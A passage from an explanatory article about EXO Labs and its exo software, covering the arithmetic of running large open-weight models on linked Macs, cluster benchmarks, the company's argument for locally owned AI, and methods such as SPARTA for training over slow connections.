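# Exo Labs: running frontier open models on clusters of consumer devices

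## The company and its case for AI on hardware people own

EXO Labs is a London company that makes exo, a free program for running large AI models on ordinary computers. Alex Cheema and Mohamed Baioumy founded it in 2024. A user installs exo on several machines, most often Macs, and connects them by cable or over a network. The program finds the machines and divides a model among their memories, so together they can run a model too large for any one of them. EXO Labs calls this local AI, because the model runs on the user's own hardware. Most AI users instead send requests over the internet to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs its models in data centers.

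Local AI depends on open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download and run. Many of the strongest come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Exo addresses the difficulty of finding a machine with enough memory to run them.

### What it takes to run a model

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which can occupy a large group of chips for months. Using the finished model is called inference. The model takes in text as tokens, often short words or parts of words, and produces its answer one token at a time, each depending on those before it. The exo program does inference, though the company has also published research on training over slow connections.

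A simple rule gives the memory a model needs:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB at 16 bits per weight. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, with some loss in answer quality, and at 4 bits the same model takes 35 GB. These figures are minimums, since a running model also needs memory for its working data. DeepSeek R1's 671 billion weights take about 336 GB at 4 bits, but Willison (2025), in *Run DeepSeek R1 or V3 with MLX Distributed*, put the requirement at 450 GB across a group of Macs.

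Once a model fits in memory, its speed depends on which of two phases it is in. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt and stores the results in the KV cache, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer, and the chip must read the weights from memory again for every token. With a single user, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can read per second, limits decode speed. Apple's M4 Max chip reads 546 GB per second, so it can write at most about 16 tokens per second with a 35 GB model.

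Mixture-of-experts models loosen this limit because they use only part of their weights for each token. EXO Labs' *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster* gives the example of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Nobody can tell in advance which 37 billion the next token will need, so all 671 billion have to be in memory. This suits Macs, which have a lot of memory of middling speed. Cheema compares a Mac Studio, which has 512 GB of memory and reads it at about 800 GB per second, with Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, which has 32 GB but reads it about twice as fast and has roughly ten times the computing power.

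### From a student project to exo 1.0

Cheema studied physics at Oxford. According to AI Engineer's *Alex Cheema*, he co-founded a game-automation startup at 16 and later built infrastructure for decentralized finance at a firm called Portofino. Baioumy has an Oxford doctorate in AI and robotics. CoinDesk's *Mohamed Baioumy* lists a Dutch moon rover, a hydrogen car and several crypto startups among his earlier projects, and gives his main goal for the company as decentralizing control over AI.

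Cheema told VentureBeat, in *You can now run the most powerful open source AI models locally* (November 2024), that his machine-learning experiments took too long on an old MacBook, so he began to wonder whether he could use friends' spare devices as well. The obstacle was slow communication between the devices, a problem he knew from his crypto work. The founders made the code public in mid-2024. Ecosyste.ms' *exo-explore/exo* dates the repository to 24 June, while VentureBeat dates the release to July. According to the early documentation, exo would run on "pretty much any device", including iPhones, Android phones and the tiny Raspberry Pi.

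At the end of December 2024, EXO Labs began "12 Days of EXO", a series of blog posts that did much to make the company known. The first post, *Transparent Benchmarks*, presented speed measurements. Later posts covered running a large model on linked Mac minis, running a small one on a Windows 98 PC, and several training topics, ending with *SPARTA*. On the seventh day, in *2024 Wrapped*, the company promised a more open license for early 2025.

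The license did not come early in 2025. In March Apple supplied Cheema with two of its largest Mac Studios, and Gruber (2025) reported that Cheema had the full DeepSeek R1 running on them within a day. Public work on the code then stopped, and a record made by Ecosyste.ms in May dates the last change to 21 March. The team presented training research at a workshop that year, and in October Willison's *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* pointed readers to a company experiment with EXO 1.0. The new version came out on 18 December 2025. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling (2025) tested it on machines lent by Apple. He liked the speed but still had trust issues because the developers "went AWOL for a while". He suspected they had been secretive because they were working so closely with Apple.

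EXO Labs changed exo's license from GPL-3.0 to Apache 2.0 with version 1.0. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its source code on the same terms, while Apache 2.0 lets a company build exo into a closed-source product. EXO Labs also shortened the list of supported hardware, which now names Macs with Apple's own chips and Linux machines, where users have to install exo from source. Interest has held up, with the exo repository's GitHub stars (a form of bookmark) rising from 28,000 in the spring of 2025 to about 47,000 in August 2026.

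The company now offers to set up exo on teams' own equipment and lists a sales address for inquiries. It also runs local.ai, a website that helps people choose a model and the hardware for it. *State of the Union* (Khalil, Cheema and colleagues, 2026), the notes to a conference panel, describes the site as comparing whole set-ups by quality of work, time and cost. It is unclear how the company funds its work. VentureBeat reported in 2024 that it had raised an undisclosed sum from unnamed private investors, and no reliable account of the amount or the backers has appeared since.

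### The argument for ownership

Cheema made the case at length at the AI Engineer Europe conference in April 2026. In *Frontier AI at Home (literally)*, Cheema (2026) explained that the company's name comes from "exocortex", an external extension of the brain. He argued that if an AI system holds a person's data, operates their tools and helps them make decisions, using it through a provider amounts to renting part of their mind. He borrowed a line from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, "Not your weights, not your brain," which plays on a crypto slogan about keeping the keys to one's own coins.

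Privacy is the oldest of the company's practical reasons for local AI. In 2024 Cheema told VentureBeat that he had put his private messages into a local model to ask whether any were urgent, and that he would not send such things to a service like ChatGPT. Privacy is also the strongest part of the case, because a model running on the user's own hardware can answer without sending any text elsewhere. This holds only if everything connected to the model is local too, and EXO Labs notes that connected tools that rely on cloud services may still need to go online.

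Another reason is the risk of losing access. Cheema told the audience about a friend in cybersecurity who was locked out of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT while doing penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weak points. This is serious for someone whose job depends on these tools, and there may be nobody to appeal to. The story is a single secondhand anecdote, and providers block such activity because it looks the same as a real attack from outside. Safety advocates would see the lack of such a block on a home machine as a drawback.

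Cheema also expects a closed market to end with a few companies holding the most capable models and rent-seeking on them, that is, charging far more than the service costs because customers have nowhere else to go. Open weights alone do not prevent this, he argued, if running them takes a million dollars of equipment. He did not discuss hosting companies, which can rent data-center chips, run an open-weight model on them and undercut their rivals. This competition already restrains prices and makes it harder for a single firm to cut anyone off, and customers do not have to buy a machine. However, it does not give them the privacy of their own hardware. People who own their hardware still depend on its manufacturer. Cheema mentioned that Apple had recently stopped selling the 512 GB Mac Studio, the model he had brought to the workshop.

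The case for local AI also depends on local models being capable enough to be useful. Cheema thinks each use of AI follows an S-curve, in which more intelligence helps a great deal up to some threshold and very little after it. His example was dictation software, where a gigantic model that reasons for minutes would be worse than a small one that types the words immediately. Summaries, to-do lists and email are similar. Curing diseases will continue to use all the computing power available, but he suggested that people might eventually do 99 percent of things locally.

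This argument is persuasive for any fixed task, but the tasks people want AI to do change. Cheema said he had doubted that AI could do much of his team's work until he tried the coding agent Claude Code around Christmas 2025 and found that it could do jobs that had previously been impossible for AI. Someone who had declared models good enough a month earlier would have been wrong about programming. He also said that he still used Anthropic's Opus model a lot and that his own cluster was idle much of the time, though he was giving it a growing range of jobs.

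### Why data centers are cheaper per token

The main economic objection to local AI is that it usually can't benefit from batching. A provider with millions of users can process many requests together, reading the model's weights once for all of them, while a person at home usually has only one request at a time.

The size of the advantage follows from a calculation that EXO Labs set out in 2024, which divides the number of weights a chip can compute on per second by the number it can read from memory per second. An M4 Max performs about 34 trillion operations per second, and each weight needs roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip can compute on about 17 trillion weights per second. At two bytes per weight, it can read only 273 billion per second, which gives a ratio of 62. With a single request, the chip's arithmetic units are therefore busy less than 2 percent of the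 time, and in principle it could serve 62 requests almost as fast as one. For Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, the ratio is 327. Real gains are smaller because the chip must also read a separate KV cache for each request, but they are still very large, and only someone serving many users at once can get them.

Cheema himself raised a strong form of the objection, that if the cloud's economics were, hypothetically, a hundred times better, local AI would always be expensive by comparison. He gave three replies.

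- **Several agents at once.** Some systems already answer a single question with a team of cooperating model instances. He pointed to xAI's Grok 4.20, which used four. One person might then generate eight simultaneous requests, a load that he said suits a Mac well.
- **Search at run time.** A program can have the model produce ten answers and use a second model to pick the best. Cheema cited research from Hugging Face, the site where most open models are published, in which a model of about 1 billion weights came closer to larger ones as it made more attempts.
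- **Continual learning.** Future models may go on adjusting their weights as they are used, so that everyone ends up with a personal version. A provider could then no longer share one reading of the weights among its customers, and Cheema thought that local AI might become ten times better relative to the cloud.

The first two replies only partly close the gap. Handling eight requests at a time would raise the M4 Max from under 2 percent of its arithmetic capacity to about 13 percent, and would cut a hundredfold disadvantage to about twelvefold. Mixture-of-experts models would gain less, since eight requests may use different parts of the model. The third reply would be decisive if it fully came true, but it assumes that the whole model changes for each person. If only a small add-on changes, providers can still batch requests through the rest of the model. Updating weights is also training,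 which requires a lot of arithmetic, Macs' main weakness.

Idle time raises the owner's cost per token further. Cheema estimated that about $40,000 of Mac Studios would run a leading open model at around 20 tokens per second. Running nonstop for three years, such a cluster would generate about 1.9 billion tokens, at a hardware cost of $21 per million. If it ran a tenth of the time, the cost would be $211 per million, before electricity. Cheema's remark that an owner never has to "pay for a token again" is true only if the purchase price is left out. He hopes that agents working around the clock will keep home machines busy. He has also thought about letting owners rent out spare capacity, but does not expect that to make sense until a great many people own such clusters.

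### A $5,000 machine by late 2027

At the same workshop, Cheema estimated that within about 18 months, by October 2027, $5,000 would buy a machine with close to frontier performance, "running quite fast". He would not yet tell friends to spend the money unless they wanted to experiment, and he expected a finished product he could recommend to take two years.

Cheema started with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that had come out the day before. It has 754 billion weights, according to the notes published with his talk, and at 16 bits they fill about 1.5 TB. The estimate of $40,000 and 20 tokens per second was for this model, whereas he thought people accustomed to the cloud expect about 50. Reaching $5,000 and 50 tokens per second would require an eightfold cut in price and two and a half times the speed, a twentyfold improvement overall. Cheema believes that better models, better software and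 hardware designed to match can deliver a hundredfold improvement. On the software side, he described how his team made the Qwen 3.5 model run 30 percent faster on Macs by merging small GPU programs that had been running separately. A hundredfold improvement would take about eighteen gains of that size, compounded.

Open models that fit on a laptop have improved quickly. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best one that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026 its score on one index of intelligence rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's memory stayed the same. The later model needed heavy quantization to fit, and the higher score does not mean it is 4.7 times as intelligent. Hardware has improved more slowly. The notes to Cheema's talk cite a study that found a 5.3-fold gain in intelligence per watt from 2023 to 2025, of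 which chips contributed a factor of only 1.7. MacRumors' *New Mac Studio Can Be Clustered Together for Faster AI Performance* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Apple began to promote groups of four new Mac Studios, which Apple says are three times as fast as one. This is good for exo, but $5,000 is not enough to buy such a group.

How likely this is depends on what "frontier" means. It seems quite possible that a $5,000 machine in late 2027 will run a model as good as the best open models of early 2026. It is much less likely to run one as good as the best models of late 2027, and Cheema himself said that the bar is always moving.

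### Llama on a Windows 98 PC

The company has also argued by example, including on the fourth of the 12 Days. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes how the team bought a Pentium II computer with 128 MB of memory on eBay for £118.88. Modern keyboards and mice did not work with it, so they found old ones, and they moved files from a MacBook using FTP, a transfer method from the early internet. They then adapted llama2.c, Karpathy's 700-line C program for running models with Meta's Llama design, to work with a 26-year-old compiler, and published the result as llama98.c.

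| Model size (weights) | Tokens per second | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 39.31 | 0.025 seconds |
| 15 million | 1.03 | about 1 second |
| 1 billion (estimated) | 0.0093 | about 108 seconds |

The team never ran the largest model in full. Even at 4 bits per weight, it would take 500 MB, four times the PC's memory, so the PC would have to read weights from its disk for every token. The team instead measured the speed of a piece of the model small enough to fit in memory, measured the disk's speed separately, and used both to estimate the full model's speed. At the estimated speed, a 200-token answer would take six hours.

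The company wrote, "If it runs on 25-year-old hardware, then it runs anywhere." This is fair as a statement about software, because nothing in the program itself requires a data center. Inference is multiplication and addition, and a few hundred lines of plain C can do it without a graphics chip or a recent operating system.

But the "it" in that sentence was a model with 260,000 weights. GLM-5.1 is 2.9 million times larger, and at 4 bits per weight would need the memory of nearly 3,000 such PCs. The Pentium would also be too slow. In all three rows of the table, the number of weights multiplied by the tokens per second is between 9 and 16 million. Even at the top of that range, and with unlimited memory, the Pentium would take about 40 minutes to produce each token from DeepSeek V3, which uses 37 billion weights for each token. The 260,000-weight model's output was also poor. A reader commenting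 on Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II* called it "one step above complete gibberish".

EXO Labs hoped to narrow the gap between what the old PC could run and frontier models with BitNet, a design in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and takes about 1.58 bits. Multiplying by a weight then only requires adding, subtracting or skipping a value. The company said it planned to train such a model in 2025. At 1.58 bits each, 754 billion weights would still take 149 GB, more than a thousand times the old PC's memory.

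By 2026 Cheema had become impatient with demonstrations of this sort. He told the workshop that people online who show a big model running on a few Raspberry Pis have probably quantized it so heavily that it is no longer much use, and that it is probably very slow to process a prompt. Phones had disappointed him too, because they got too hot to hold in his team's tests and he estimated that a battery would last about an hour. He advises anyone who wants a capable cluster to start with machines that have proper graphics processors and plenty of memory.

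## Large models on linked machines: Mac minis, Mac Studios and an Nvidia pairing

### How exo splits and serves a model

On such a cluster, the copies of exo find one another without configuration and build a map of the machines that includes each one's memory and each link's delay and bandwidth. When the user picks a model, exo uses this map to work out how to divide the model among the machines. A developer can also ask for a list of every arrangement that would fit and choose one.

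A language model consists of several dozen layers, blocks of weights that the calculation passes through in order. Exo can split the model across machines in two ways. Under pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a run of consecutive layers and sends its result to the next machine. Under tensor parallelism, each machine holds a slice of every layer, and all of them work on the same layer at once. On Macs, Exo runs the calculation on MLX, Apple's free machine-learning library for its own chips.

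Once the model has loaded, other software can send requests to the cluster as it would to a cloud provider. Exo accepts the request formats of OpenAI, Claude and Ollama, a popular program for running models on a single computer, so an application written for one of those needs little more than a new address. Every machine in the cluster accepts requests and offers a web page for chatting with the model. Exo can download additional models from Hugging Face. Some include their own code, which exo runs only if the user allows it.

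### Eight Mac minis, December 2024

For the second of the 12 Days, EXO Labs linked eight Mac minis, each with an M4 Pro chip and 64 GB of memory, for a total of 512 GB. *prima.cpp* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a competing program, reports that Exo at the time used pipeline parallelism and gave each machine layers in proportion to its memory. The company ran three models at 4 bits per weight, and the largest was the fastest.

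The explanation is the amount of memory each model has to read. Under pipeline parallelism the machines take turns, so seven of the eight are waiting at any moment, and a single request never gets more than one machine's memory bandwidth. This gives a ceiling on decode speed:

tokens per second = bandwidth of one machine ÷ bytes of weights read per token

The M4 Pro reads memory at 273 GB per second, half the rate of the M4 Max. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, which take up 18.5 GB at 4 bits per weight. The two Llama models use all their weights for each token. In the table below, the measured speeds come from EXO Labs and the ceilings come from the formula.

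| Model | Read per token | Ceiling (tokens per second) | Measured | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, 671 billion | 18.5 GB | 14.8 | 5.37 | 36% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 35 GB | 7.8 | 3.89 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 202.5 GB | 1.35 | 0.88 | 65% |

The ceilings put the models in the right order, but DeepSeek V3 fell furthest short of its own. It took 186 milliseconds per token, of which reading the weights accounts for only 68. Llama 70B took 257 milliseconds, of which reading accounts for 128. The remainder is about 120 milliseconds in both cases, although Llama 70B reads nearly twice as much per token. This looks like a roughly fixed delay from passing each token through eight machines. Llama 405B had a larger remainder, about 390 milliseconds, perhaps because it has more layers and because no chip quite reaches its nominal bandwidth. A fixed delay proportionally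 slows models that read little per token the most, and those are the mixture-of-experts models that otherwise suit Macs best.

At these speeds DeepSeek V3 would write a 200-token answer in about 40 seconds. Llama 405B would need more than four minutes, including 30 seconds before the first word. Llama 70B did not need a cluster, since its 35 GB fit in one Mac mini. A single Mac mini has the same maximum speed as the cluster, 7.8 tokens per second, and no hand-offs between machines, so the other seven probably slowed the model down.

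Pipeline parallelism lets a cluster run models that would not otherwise fit in memory and handle several requests at once, with each machine working on a different one. According to the early documentation, adding weaker devices would slow down each request but raise the cluster's total output. One of the documentation's example clusters combined an 8 GB Mac mini with two Raspberry Pi 400s, which together had enough memory for a model of 8 billion weights at 16 bits.

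Dividing a model by memory works badly on such a mixture, because a device with plenty of memory and a slow processor gets a large share of the work and the other devices have to wait for it. Li and colleagues designed their program for ordinary home devices and took processor and disk speed into account. They reported that, in their own tests, it produced tokens 5 to 17 times faster than exo and two other programs. A 70-billion-weight model still ran at only about 1.5 tokens per second on four home devices.

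EXO Labs instead dropped phones and Raspberry Pis. The notes to the 2026 panel by Khalil and colleagues describe exo as software for "Macs and workstations", and the company has archived the first version as ex-exo.

### Four Mac Studios, December 2025

Exo 1.0 added tensor parallelism, which lets a cluster run a model faster as well as hold it. If four machines each hold a quarter of every layer, they can all read their parts at the same time, which in principle raises the maximum speed fourfold. But the machines must communicate constantly, because each produces only a partial result and they have to combine these before any of them can continue.

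Suppose a model has 60 layers, about as many as the Chinese model Kimi K2, and the Macs running it exchange results twice per layer, or 120 times per token. The messages are small, so delay matters more than bandwidth. Geerling reports a delay of 300 microseconds between two Macs over an ordinary Thunderbolt connection. The exchanges alone would then take 36 milliseconds per token, limiting the model to 28 tokens per second even if the calculation took no time. RDMA, which Apple added in macOS 26.2, lets one Mac access another's memory directly, with little involvement from either machine's processor or operating system. It cuts the delay to under 50 microseconds and the total to under 6 milliseconds per token. EXO Labs advertises a 99 percent reduction in delay, but Geerling's figures support only a reduction of at least 83 percent.

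Apple lent Geerling four Mac Studios with M3 Ultra chips, two with 512 GB of memory at $11,699 each and two with 256 GB at $8,099 each. The cluster had 1.5 TB of memory in all and would have cost just under $40,000. Running exo, it generated 32 tokens per second with Qwen3-235B, a model from Alibaba, and about 30 with Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights and does not fit on any single Mac.

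Geerling ran the same models with llama.cpp, a widely used free program that splits a model's layers across machines and did not support RDMA. On Qwen3-235B, exo became faster with each machine he added, while llama.cpp became slower. On DeepSeek V3.1, llama.cpp gained a little speed with two machines, which surprised him. The comparison is mostly between tensor parallelism with RDMA and layer-splitting without it, and he expected llama.cpp to improve if its developers added RDMA.

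A second tester, Weinbach (2025), had a nearly identical set-up, also on loan from Apple. *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports about 25 tokens per second for Kimi K2 Thinking, against 5 over a standard connection. The difference of 160 milliseconds per token is several times more than the delays above can explain, so ordinary networking probably slowed the cluster in other ways too. The two testers' results roughly agree, which makes the speeds credible, though both published on the day of exo's release and used hardware that Apple had chosen.

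These speeds are still far below the theoretical maximum. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion weights per token, about 16 GB at 4 bits. Four M3 Ultras, each reading a quarter of that at 819 GB per second, could generate around 200 tokens per second. At the measured 30, each token took 33 milliseconds, of which reading the weights accounts for about 5. Exchanges between the machines take some of the rest. Apple's *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX*, a 2026 session for developers, points to repeated synchronization as another source of delay, because the calculation runs on the graphics processor and the communication on the main processor.

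Models that use all their weights gain more speed from a cluster, because the machines do more computation between exchanges. In Apple's session, four M3 Ultras ran the 27-billion-weight Qwen 3.6 at nearly three times the speed of one. EXO Labs advertises speedups of up to 1.8 times on two machines and 3.2 times on four. For the very large mixture-of-experts models that people most want to run at home, extra Macs still help mainly by adding memory.

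Weinbach measured a peak draw of less than 450 watts for all four machines together. At 25 tokens per second, that is at most 5 kilowatt-hours per million tokens, or about a dollar of electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The hardware is the main expense, and Weinbach wrote that buying such a cluster to run a model for himself made no sense because "buying inference per token is cheaper". He saw more point in it for a video or engineering team that already owns several Mac Studios and could link them. The machines would have to be close together because fast Thunderbolt cables are short.

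Reliability was a bigger problem than speed. Geerling was using prerelease software, and the developers fixed many bugs as he worked. When RDMA failed, he had to shut down and restart the whole cluster, a process he was glad he had automated. Some of the trouble came from outside exo. When he ran a standard scientific benchmark over Thunderbolt without exo or RDMA, two Macs crashed within about a minute.

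In spring 2026, EXO Labs' *EXO v1.0.71 Release Notes* listed a fix for a later fault that corrupted output in the step where machines add their partial results together. This was potentially worse than a crash, because a user could easily mistake corrupted output for an ordinary model error.

The cables also limit how far a cluster can grow. Geerling could not find a Thunderbolt 5 switch, a box that every machine could plug into, so each Mac needs a cable to every other Mac. Four Macs need six cables, and six Macs would need fifteen. Apple's own cables cost $70 each. He had seen no RDMA cluster larger than four Macs, though he thought the number of ports might allow more. Apple's 2026 session describes a ring as an alternative, with each Mac connected only to its two neighbors. A ring is easier to expand, but messages between distant machines must pass through the ones in between, and the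 added delay is a serious drawback for tensor parallelism.

### An Nvidia machine for reading, a Mac for writing

Two months before exo 1.0 came out, EXO Labs described a cluster that divided inference between machines by phase instead of by layer. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, performs about 100 trillion operations per second but reads only 273 GB of memory per second. An M3 Ultra Mac Studio performs about 26 trillion operations per second and reads 819 GB. Prefill, which processes the prompt, depends on arithmetic, while decode, which generates the answer, depends on memory bandwidth, so the company ran prefill on the Spark and decode on the Mac.

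The Mac cannot start generating text until it has the KV cache, which the Spark builds as it processes the prompt. If the Spark sent the cache only after finishing the whole prompt, the wait could cancel out the gain. But each layer of the model has its own part of the cache, so the Spark can send one layer's part while it computes the next. As long as sending a layer takes less time than computing one, the network adds almost no delay.

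Longer prompts make this easier. The amount of data to send grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, while the arithmetic of comparing every token with every other grows with its square. EXO Labs expressed the condition for hiding the transfer completely as

s > (P ÷ B) × q ÷ K

where s is the prompt length in tokens, P the operations per second, B the bits per second on the network link, q the bits per stored value and K a constant that depends on the model's design. With the Spark and a link of 10 billion bits per second, P ÷ B is 10,000. At 8 bits per value, Llama 3 70B, with a K of 16, needs a prompt of more than 5,000 tokens. Llama 3 8B needs 10,000, and the older Llama 2 7B, which stores far more data per token relative to its arithmetic, needs 40,000.

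The company's benchmark used Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt of 8,192 tokens, which is below its own threshold. Even so, the combined time was exactly the Spark's prefill plus the Mac's decode, with nothing added for the transfer. This is plausible because the formula leaves out multiplication by the weights, which is most of the computation at this length. At two operations per weight for each token, that multiplication takes about 1.3 seconds on the Spark, while sending the cache, which is roughly half a gigabyte at 8 bits, takes only about 0.4 seconds over the link.

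Inference was 2.8 times faster than on the Mac alone, the figure Willison reported, rather than the four times stated in the post's title. Only prefill, at 3.8 times faster, came close to four. The overall gain also depends on the answer being only 32 tokens long. The last column of the table below is calculated from the same prefill times and decode speeds, but for a 1,000-token answer.

| Set-up | Prefill | Decode, 32 tokens | Total | Total with 1,000 tokens (calculated) |
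|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark alone | 1.47 s | 2.87 s | 4.34 s | 91.2 s |
| Mac Studio alone | 5.57 s | 0.85 s | 6.42 s | 32.1 s |
| Both | 1.47 s | 0.85 s | 2.32 s | 28.0 s |

With the longer answer, the speedup over the Mac alone shrinks to 1.15 times. The pairing saves 4.1 seconds of waiting at the start, however long the answer is. That is valuable for pulling one fact from a long document, or for a coding agent that rereads many files before making a small change. It matters little in a conversation with short questions and long replies.

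The pairing also limits the size of the model. Both phases use all the layers, so each machine needs its own copy of the weights. A single Spark has 128 GB of memory, so it could not do the prefill for DeepSeek V3, even with 4-bit weights.

No independent group appears to have reproduced the result. The nearest attempt is Nino's *Distributed LLM Inference on NVIDIA Blackwell and Apple Silicon via 10GbE*, published on the blog of a company that sells access to cloud models. Nino connected a Spark to an older Mac Studio, but exo hung indefinitely on the Nvidia side. He switched to llama.cpp, which split the model's layers between the machines instead of giving prefill to one and decode to the other. Prefill for an 8-billion-weight model rose from 76 to 318 tokens per second, while decode fell from 92 to 53. The prefill baseline is strangely low, since a chip can process a prompt's tokens together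 and should read much faster than it writes. EXO Labs' Mac read about 1,470 tokens per second with a similar model. Nino's test therefore supports little more than the general point that splitting every token's work over a slow link makes decode slower.

Users of the public version could not repeat the experiment either. EXO Labs wrote in October 2025 that exo 1.0 did all of this automatically. But the Spark runs Linux, and according to the company's documentation in August 2026, exo still used only the main processor on Linux, and support for graphics chips was under development. Parij, Paudel and colleagues described the same restriction in *Cascadia* in September 2026.

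### Speeds and prices in late 2026

Newer Macs have since weakened the case for adding an Nvidia machine. The M5 Ultra chip has dedicated hardware for the multiplications that dominate prefill. In tests on single Mac Studios, Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) found that the M5 Ultra produced the first token up to 4.6 times sooner than the M3 Ultra. The comparison with the Spark's 3.8 times is rough because the tests used different models, but a buyer can now get a similar improvement without a second kind of computer. Decode was 1.6 times faster, helped by a rise in memory bandwidth from 819 GB to 1.2 TB per second.

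Apple published these figures on 15 October 2026, as Meta released Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model with 816 billion weights that uses 42 billion for each token. At 4 bits it takes 493 GB, more than the simple rule gives, because the format also stores scaling factors. With working data added, it is too large even for a 512 GB machine. Four M5 Ultra Mac Studios using tensor parallelism generated more than 36 tokens per second with 8,192 tokens of context. In December 2024, the Mac minis generated 5.37 tokens per second with a model that uses a similar number of weights per token, so speed rose nearly sevenfold in 22 months.

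Apple ran the tests with its own MLX tools, not exo. Exo relies on the same library and may well come close, but these results are evidence about the hardware and MLX. Four M5 Ultras could in theory read the active weights about 190 times per second, and the cluster reached less than a fifth of that rate, which leaves a lot of room for better software.

Voorhees (2026), in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model*, put the price of the 256 GB version of the new Mac Studio at over $11,000. Four of them, enough to hold Muse Spark Open, cost more than $44,000. The 512 GB version returned to sale soon afterwards. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* gave its starting price as $22,299 and calculated that the memory upgrade cost about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as in 2025. Two of these machines can also hold the model, for about $44,600.

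## SPARTA: training a model over slow connections

All of these clusters run models that someone else trained in a data center. EXO Labs also wants people to train models on their own machines, and in the "12 Days" posts it compared the idea to SETI@home, in which millions of home computers helped search for extraterrestrial life. Training is harder to spread across machines than inference because every weight changes at every step, and each machine has to receive the others' changes. During inference the weights stay fixed, so the machines only exchange small intermediate results.

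### Keeping the copies in agreement

Training is usually divided among machines through data parallelism. Every machine holds a complete copy of the model and trains on a different batch of text. At each step, the machine calculates the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, and uses a rule called an optimizer to adjust the weights to reduce it. Training on different batches makes the copies slightly different, so the machines average them before the next step.

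EXO Labs gave the example of a model with 7 billion weights, which take up 14 GB at 16 bits each. Synchronizing two copies takes about half a second over a data-center link of 200 gigabits per second, and about 20 minutes over a home line of 100 megabits per second. Suppose the training text is 1,000 books, a machine takes a minute to process each one, and two machines synchronize after each batch of one book per machine. One machine finishes in 1,000 minutes, and two machines in a data center finish in 505. Two machines on the home line need 10,500 minutes, which is more than a week and about ten times as long as one machine. Two machines are faster than one only if synchronizing takes less time than processing a batch.

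Real home connections are often worse, since uploads tend to be slower than downloads. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts typical upload speeds at around 60 megabits per second and calculates that training a model of DeepSeek V3's size this way would take 5,000 years.

### DiLoCo

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, published in 2023, makes the machines synchronize less often. Each one trains alone for H steps with an ordinary "inner" optimizer. The machines then compare how far they have moved, and a second, "outer" optimizer updates the shared model. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo*, set out the outer step, which in simplified notation is

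Δ = average over machines of (shared weights − own weights after H steps)

m = β × previous m + Δ

new shared weights = shared weights − α × (Δ + β × m)

where α is the step size and m is momentum, a running total of past changes in which older ones count for less (β is below 1). Momentum matters a good deal. In tests with a 512-million-weight model on eight workers, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.76 with it and 2.87 without it. Synchronizing at every step gave 2.69, so DiLoCo lost a little quality even when the machines synchronized every 15 steps.

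EXO Labs calculated that with H = 500, two machines on the home line would finish the 1,000 books in 520 minutes. But each machine has only 500 books, so in this example they synchronize only once, at the end. In its later post on SPARTA, the company warned that merging two models trained separately often produces gibberish. The 520 minutes is therefore a fair estimate of the time, but not evidence that the resulting model would be any good. A real DiLoCo run has many rounds, and each round still moves all 14 GB at once.

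### Averaging a small share at every step

SPARTA, short for Sparse Parameter Averaging for Reduced-communication Training, keeps the frequent synchronization and cuts the amount of data. Matthew Reed and Mohamed Baioumy led the research at EXO Labs. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Each machine takes an ordinary training step on its own batch.
2. The machines select the same small random set of weights, for example 0.1 percent of them.
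3. They average those weights, and each machine replaces its own values with the averages. The other weights stay as they are.
4. After the next training step, the machines select a new random set.

Sending only 0.1 percent of the weights at each step cuts the 14 GB transfer to 14 MB, which takes about one second on the home line. The copies never become identical, but each weight is reset to the group average about once every 1,000 steps.

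Ajanthan, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncMesh*, give a mathematical reason why averaging a small share of the weights can be enough. If the machines average a share p at each step, the expected disagreement between copies, measured as squared distance from their mean, is multiplied by 1 − p each time. It would take about 690 steps to halve at 0.1 percent per step, and about 140 at 0.5 percent. New batches keep pushing the copies apart, and the proof that they still converge requires a smaller training step size when p is smaller. In practice Ajanthan and colleagues used the standard step size, so the case for SPARTA as people use it rests on experiments.

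The table extends EXO Labs' example to SPARTA. The last two rows are calculated from the same assumptions.

| Method | Data per exchange | Exchanges | Time for 1,000 books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full synchronization at every step | 14 GB | 500 | 10,500 minutes |
| DiLoCo, every 500 steps | 14 GB | 1 | 520 minutes |
| SPARTA, 0.1% at every step | 14 MB | 500 | 509 minutes |
| SPARTA, 0.5% every 20 steps | 70 MB | 25 | 502 minutes |

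DiLoCo sends 14 GB every 500 steps, an average of 28 MB per step, which is only twice as much as SPARTA at 0.1 percent. SPARTA's main advantage over DiLoCo is that it spreads the traffic evenly, so the machines never have to stop for 20 minutes. Because weights change slowly, an average that arrives a few steps late is still useful, and the exchange can run in the background.

### What EXO Labs tested

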